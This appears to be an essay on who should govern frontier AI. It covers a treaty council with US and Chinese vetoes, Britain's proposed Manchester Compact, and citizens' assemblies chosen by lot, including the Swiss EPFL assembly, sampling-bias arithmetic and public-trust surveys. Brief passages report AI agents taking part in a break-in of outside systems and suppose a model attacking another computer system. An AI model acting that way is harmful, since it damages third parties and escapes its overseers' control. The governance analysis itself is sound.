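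India's 1956 complaint applies more strongly here, since even the first IAEA Board had 23 members. India has already called for wider control of AI. At the G20 summit of major economies in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for a global compact that would keep people responsible for decisions, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Countries including South Africa and Brazil argued there for governing AI collectively, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Their citizens would suffer as much as anyone if a treaty failed, and would also lose whatever benefits the ban delayed.

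One objection is that a fairer body would control nothing if the strongest states rejected it. An agency with 190 equal votes would be useless to its members if it could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories. The United States had already rejected centralised international control of AI when it stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and did not join its declaration. It later opposed even the UN panel.

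That is a strong argument for giving the United States and China a veto, but not for denying other states a vote. The Council could add ten members elected by the other states, and relaxing a limit could require the consent of both governments and at least six of the ten. Either great power could still block the change, as could any five of the elected members, so the two governments could no longer agree between themselves to end the ban and share the gains. The simpler rule could still apply to tightening a limit in an emergency, so that the extra members wouldn't slow it down. Scher and colleagues leave room for something like this, because they expect states with leverage over AI development to bargain for seats. A country like the Netherlands could probably get one, but Kenya lacks similar leverage.

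Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member. The draft suggests that Taiwan follow the rules without joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then have no formal say in the treaty.

### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent current effort at an international agreement comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads the group in 2027. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has named four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit.

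None of these comes with an institution. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* offers other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute and promises proposals for international technical standards, but it does not mention a new agency, a voting rule or a right of inspection. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico expects Britain to begin with private talks when it takes over the G20 in December 2026. One person familiar with the government's discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

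Burnham's own model is the G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008. In September he praised its small working groups, which agreed on principles for each country to put into practice, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported. As part of that response, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate standards and review how its members apply them. The Board works by consensus and can't force a member to do anything. A similar board for AI could spread good testing methods and expose governments that ignored them, but it would have no inspectors of its own.

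The compact also needs American and Chinese support. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Johannesburg declaration shows that the G20 can publish a text without Washington, but that would not let anyone check an American laboratory. Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait for the Manchester summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the British government wants independent experts to do the checking, its negotiators will have to propose who appoints them and whether a country can turn them away.

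## Members of the public chosen by lot: citizens' assemblies

Companies, ministers and groups of governments appoint almost everyone who oversees AI, and all of them have an interest in who gets the job. Sortition, or choosing the members of a body by lot, would take that choice away from them. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. In a citizens' assembly, the modern form of sortition, a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Several assemblies have discussed AI, but they have only given advice.

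### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Invitation. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, and the organisers wrote to all of them.
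2. Volunteering. 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for all four days.
3. Balancing. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position. They then held a weighted lottery, which gave better odds to volunteers from groups that were short of people.
4. Briefing. The members questioned AI specialists and met two national legislators.
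5. Deliberation. Working in small groups and full sessions, they reduced eight clusters of issues to five.
6. Recommendations. They drafted proposals on each issue and voted where they had to choose between them.

Balancing the assembly's membership gives volunteers unequal chances of selection. Of the 161 volunteers who gave their political position, 11 were well to the right. To give them four of the 40 seats, the organisers would have to give each a 36% chance of selection, compared with about 22% for everyone else. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible once organisers have to correct a skewed pool, so they can only keep the gap small.

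### Chance and bias

Suppose 30% of the public wants to ban a certain kind of AI model. In a body of 12 people drawn purely at random, a majority (at least seven) would want the ban about 4% of the time. In a body of 100, a majority would want it about once in 110,000 draws.

These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. In Switzerland, only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered. When so few volunteer, a small difference in willingness can skew the pool. If 4% of the ban's supporters volunteered and 2% of everyone else did, supporters would make up 46% of the volunteers. If 60% of the people invited volunteered, the same distortion would require 92% of supporters and 46% of everyone else to volunteer, which seems much less likely.

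The table gives the chance of a majority for the ban when organisers draw the body from volunteers by a plain lottery.

| Supporters' willingness to volunteer | Supporters' share of volunteers | Body of 12 | Body of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else's | 30% | 4% | 0.001% |
| Twice as high | 46% | 29% | 19% |
| Three times as high | 56% | 56% | 88% |

In the last row, the larger body is more likely to mislead. Adding members reduces bad luck, but it does nothing about bias.

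Balancing corrects bias only in the traits that organisers measure. University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the Swiss questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final assembly. But nobody knows what the 6,266 people who did not reply think about AI.

Balancing a group by age, education and politics does not necessarily balance its opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested this with 1,151 British survey respondents. They used an algorithm to select panels from this pool and compared each panel's concern about climate change with the pool's. Panels balanced by demographic traits matched the pool no better than random samples did, and adding party affiliation barely helped. The panels matched well only when the researchers balanced them on climate concern itself.

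An assembly on AI should therefore probably balance its members' views on AI. The Swiss organisers asked about those views in their questionnaire but did not list them among their criteria. No census records opinions, so the target would have to come from a survey, which may have the same bias. People can also misstate their opinions to improve their odds of selection, and opinions are harder to check than ages. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) proposes judging selection methods partly by how little anyone can gain by lying. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would address the bias more directly, but few governments would fine people for not attending an assembly on AI policy.

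### What the Swiss members wanted

The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. It did not specify who should appoint the head of the office or the auditors.

By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, a statistically significant change according to an exit survey that 39 of them completed. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. However, EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation, and an EPFL professor, Marcel Salathé, gave the main introduction to AI. One proposal asks for long-term research funding and names EPFL as a possible recipient.

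None of this shows that anyone steered the members. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey sent with the invitations. But a high neutrality score is limited evidence, because members can't easily notice an argument that no speaker made. In the invitation survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members ask for limits on AI's autonomous decisions, but none of their proposals deals directly with losing control of it.

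The organisers published the proposals as a "working basis" for further discussion, with no promise of a reply from the Swiss government. Ireland has a better procedure. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, which may have to give reasons for rejecting any of them. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

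### Forums run by companies

Also in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the first industry-wide forum. The project used Deliberative Polling, in which people read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups, then give their opinions in a survey. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefings.

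Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta reports these findings in *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) and calls public consultation an important step, but does not commit to changing any product.

Meta's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covered who should be able to stop a company from releasing an agent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this dependence on organisers as the major weakness of citizens' assemblies. Sponsors and organising committees choose the experts and set the priorities, and members rarely manage to redefine the problem. The Swiss members had more freedom because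 they chose their own five issues.

An earlier Meta forum, on generative AI, had a control group of about 1,000 people who took the surveys without deliberating, which helps researchers separate the effects of the discussion from those of the news. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the forum, and in several countries people became much more positive about AI's benefits. They may simply have learned that AI was useful, but Meta sells AI products and would gain from this change whether or not the briefings were fair.

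In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, who called for citizens' assemblies after OpenAI's board crisis, reviews what companies did with earlier public-input exercises. In 2023 Anthropic gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them that was less biased in some areas than its standard model. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which a small internal team wrote with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public input. Landemore advised that programme and thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

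### Whom people trust

The largest recent experiment on this subject is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in who would develop the regulation ("government authorities" or "technology firms"), whether its aim was safety or innovation, and whether it was national or international.

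People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and varied by country. Respondents in Britain, Germany, China and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred companies, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Chinese respondents favoured national rules and Americans were undecided, which matters because an international agency would need both countries. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it is indirect evidence about who should approve a frontier model.

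In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. They asked about increasingly capable AI systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The most common answer was "None of the above". More than half of those who did choose an option picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. The question is about running the systems, though, and someone might trust a company to operate a model but not to inspect it.

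Neither team offered independent scientists as an option, though scientists tend to do well when pollsters include them. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. But people may trust scientists most and still want a government in charge. When the survey asked who should have primary responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and only 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, while 27% didn't know.

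American polls also put experts first but show more trust in companies. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, 61% trust technology companies and 51% trust federal agencies. Fathom promotes independent verifiers, so it has an interest in this result. Trust in government also depends on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. An overseer whom a president can dismiss may therefore lose the trust of one party's supporters each time the presidency changes party.

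### Values beforehand, incidents to specialists

One argument is that citizens' assemblies should decide what risks society should accept and set limits on emergency powers before anyone needs them, while specialists investigate incidents. OpenAI's own staff took a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to their models. An assembly of forty people meeting at weekends could not have done so sooner, and its members would have needed secret details of the break-in that could help other attackers.

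A citizens' assembly could recommend when a government may switch off a model that millions of people use. For example, it could propose that officials may halt a model for up to 14 days if it attacks an outside computer system, that they must inform parliament within 48 hours, and that any longer halt needs a vote. If parliament put these rules into law, officials could act within hours of an attack. A second assembly could later read an account of what the officials did, with the dangerous details removed, and judge whether they had followed the rules.

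This division of work is sensible, but it requires an assembly to do more than state principles. The Swiss members described AI as a "good servant, bad master", which is hard to disagree with but doesn't help an overseer decide whether to release a model. A more useful question would be whether people would accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance that a model contributes to a disaster in exchange for faster medical research. Specialists would have to supply the estimates and would disagree about them, but members could still decide what they would want if the chance were one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

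Rules made in advance also go out of date. An assembly that set emergency limits in 2024 would probably not have foreseen 700 agents taking part in a break-in. Such limits should expire after a year or two unless a new assembly reviews them.

### Letting assemblies choose the overseers

Other proposals would give randomly chosen citizens the power to make decisions. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a council of 100 Americans who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave, from drafts by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that didn't train its models on one of the three would lose access to federal contracts that required this.

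Frazier's council would have much more influence than an advisory assembly, but it would also be easier to lobby. A company would have two years to get to know the council's 100 members, whereas it has little time to approach the members of a four-day assembly after the organisers draw their names. The council would also learn about AI from material compiled by experts in government and industry.

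An assembly could go further and appoint overseers. This would suit ordinary citizens better than investigating an incident, because juries already judge whether people are honest and careful. The members could question each candidate in public, choose one and then disband, with no prospect of a favour in return. This would also give one answer to Dahl's question about who picks the first guardians. A company could try this without a new law. Anthropic's trust, for instance, had an empty fifth seat in late October 2026, and the trustees could agree to elect whomever an assembly chose. For a federal regulator, an assembly could only recommend a candidate, because the US Constitution gives the appointment of federal officers to the president, the courts and heads of departments.

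Whoever wrote the shortlist would still have a lot of influence, as the Secretary-General does over the UN's scientific panel. The assembly's members would need the right to reject the whole list and ask for another.

Dismissal is riskier. An overseer who has blocked a popular model might face an assembly that can't see the secret evidence behind the decision. Chance also matters more when opinion is close. If 55% of the public would vote to dismiss an overseer after hearing the case, a random assembly of 100 people would fail to produce a majority for dismissal about 18% of the time. If 45% would, the assembly would still dismiss the overseer about 13% of the time. Requiring 67 votes would make dismissals that most of the public opposes extremely rare, but it would also keep some overseers whom a narrow majority wanted to remove.

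If a company or minister could call a vote to dismiss an overseer at any time, they would do it just after an unpopular decision. Athens used boards chosen by lot to examine its officials at the end of their terms. If an assembly decided only whether to renew an overseer's term, it would vote on a fixed date that no company or minister could bring forward.

### Nobody elected them

The members of an assembly answer to no one, because voters can't remove them and they go back to their jobs after the last session. Being typical of the public does not give them a right to rule it, any more than expertise gives scientists one. This is a strong objection to an assembly that makes binding decisions, but it matters less if elected politicians create the assembly, give it a narrow task and can overrule it as long as they publish their reasons.

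Voters can also have the final say. In 2018 the Irish voted to allow abortion after an assembly had recommended it. In 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes on family and care, which the government had reworded from another assembly's proposals. The conclusions of a randomly chosen body can differ from the public's partly because its members have spent days hearing evidence that other voters have not. That may improve their judgement, but it also weakens the claim that they speak for everyone else.

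People may not feel represented by an assembly that matches the population in age, sex and region if few of its members share their political party. Kalayci and colleagues asked British respondents which of two imaginary members of an assembly would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing a party mattered far more than sharing an age group, sex or region. For an assembly on climate change, party still mattered most when the descriptions of the members included it, followed by concern about the climate.

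The objection is hardest to answer for a world assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang call for a world assembly, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace of AI development. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but any hunter who fears the others will give up chases a hare instead. They think the United States and China would both prefer a shared slowdown if each could be sure of the other. Independent evaluators could check whether companies were keeping to the slowdown, but rivals would also need a witness they both believed.

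An assembly chosen by lot has a better claim to neutrality than evaluators whom the companies invite. But an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. The American government voted against a UN panel that can only write reports, and it is unlikely to let an assembly like this slow down American companies. The organisers would also need access to China's population records to choose the 17 Chinese members at random, and those members would have to feel free to disagree with their government.
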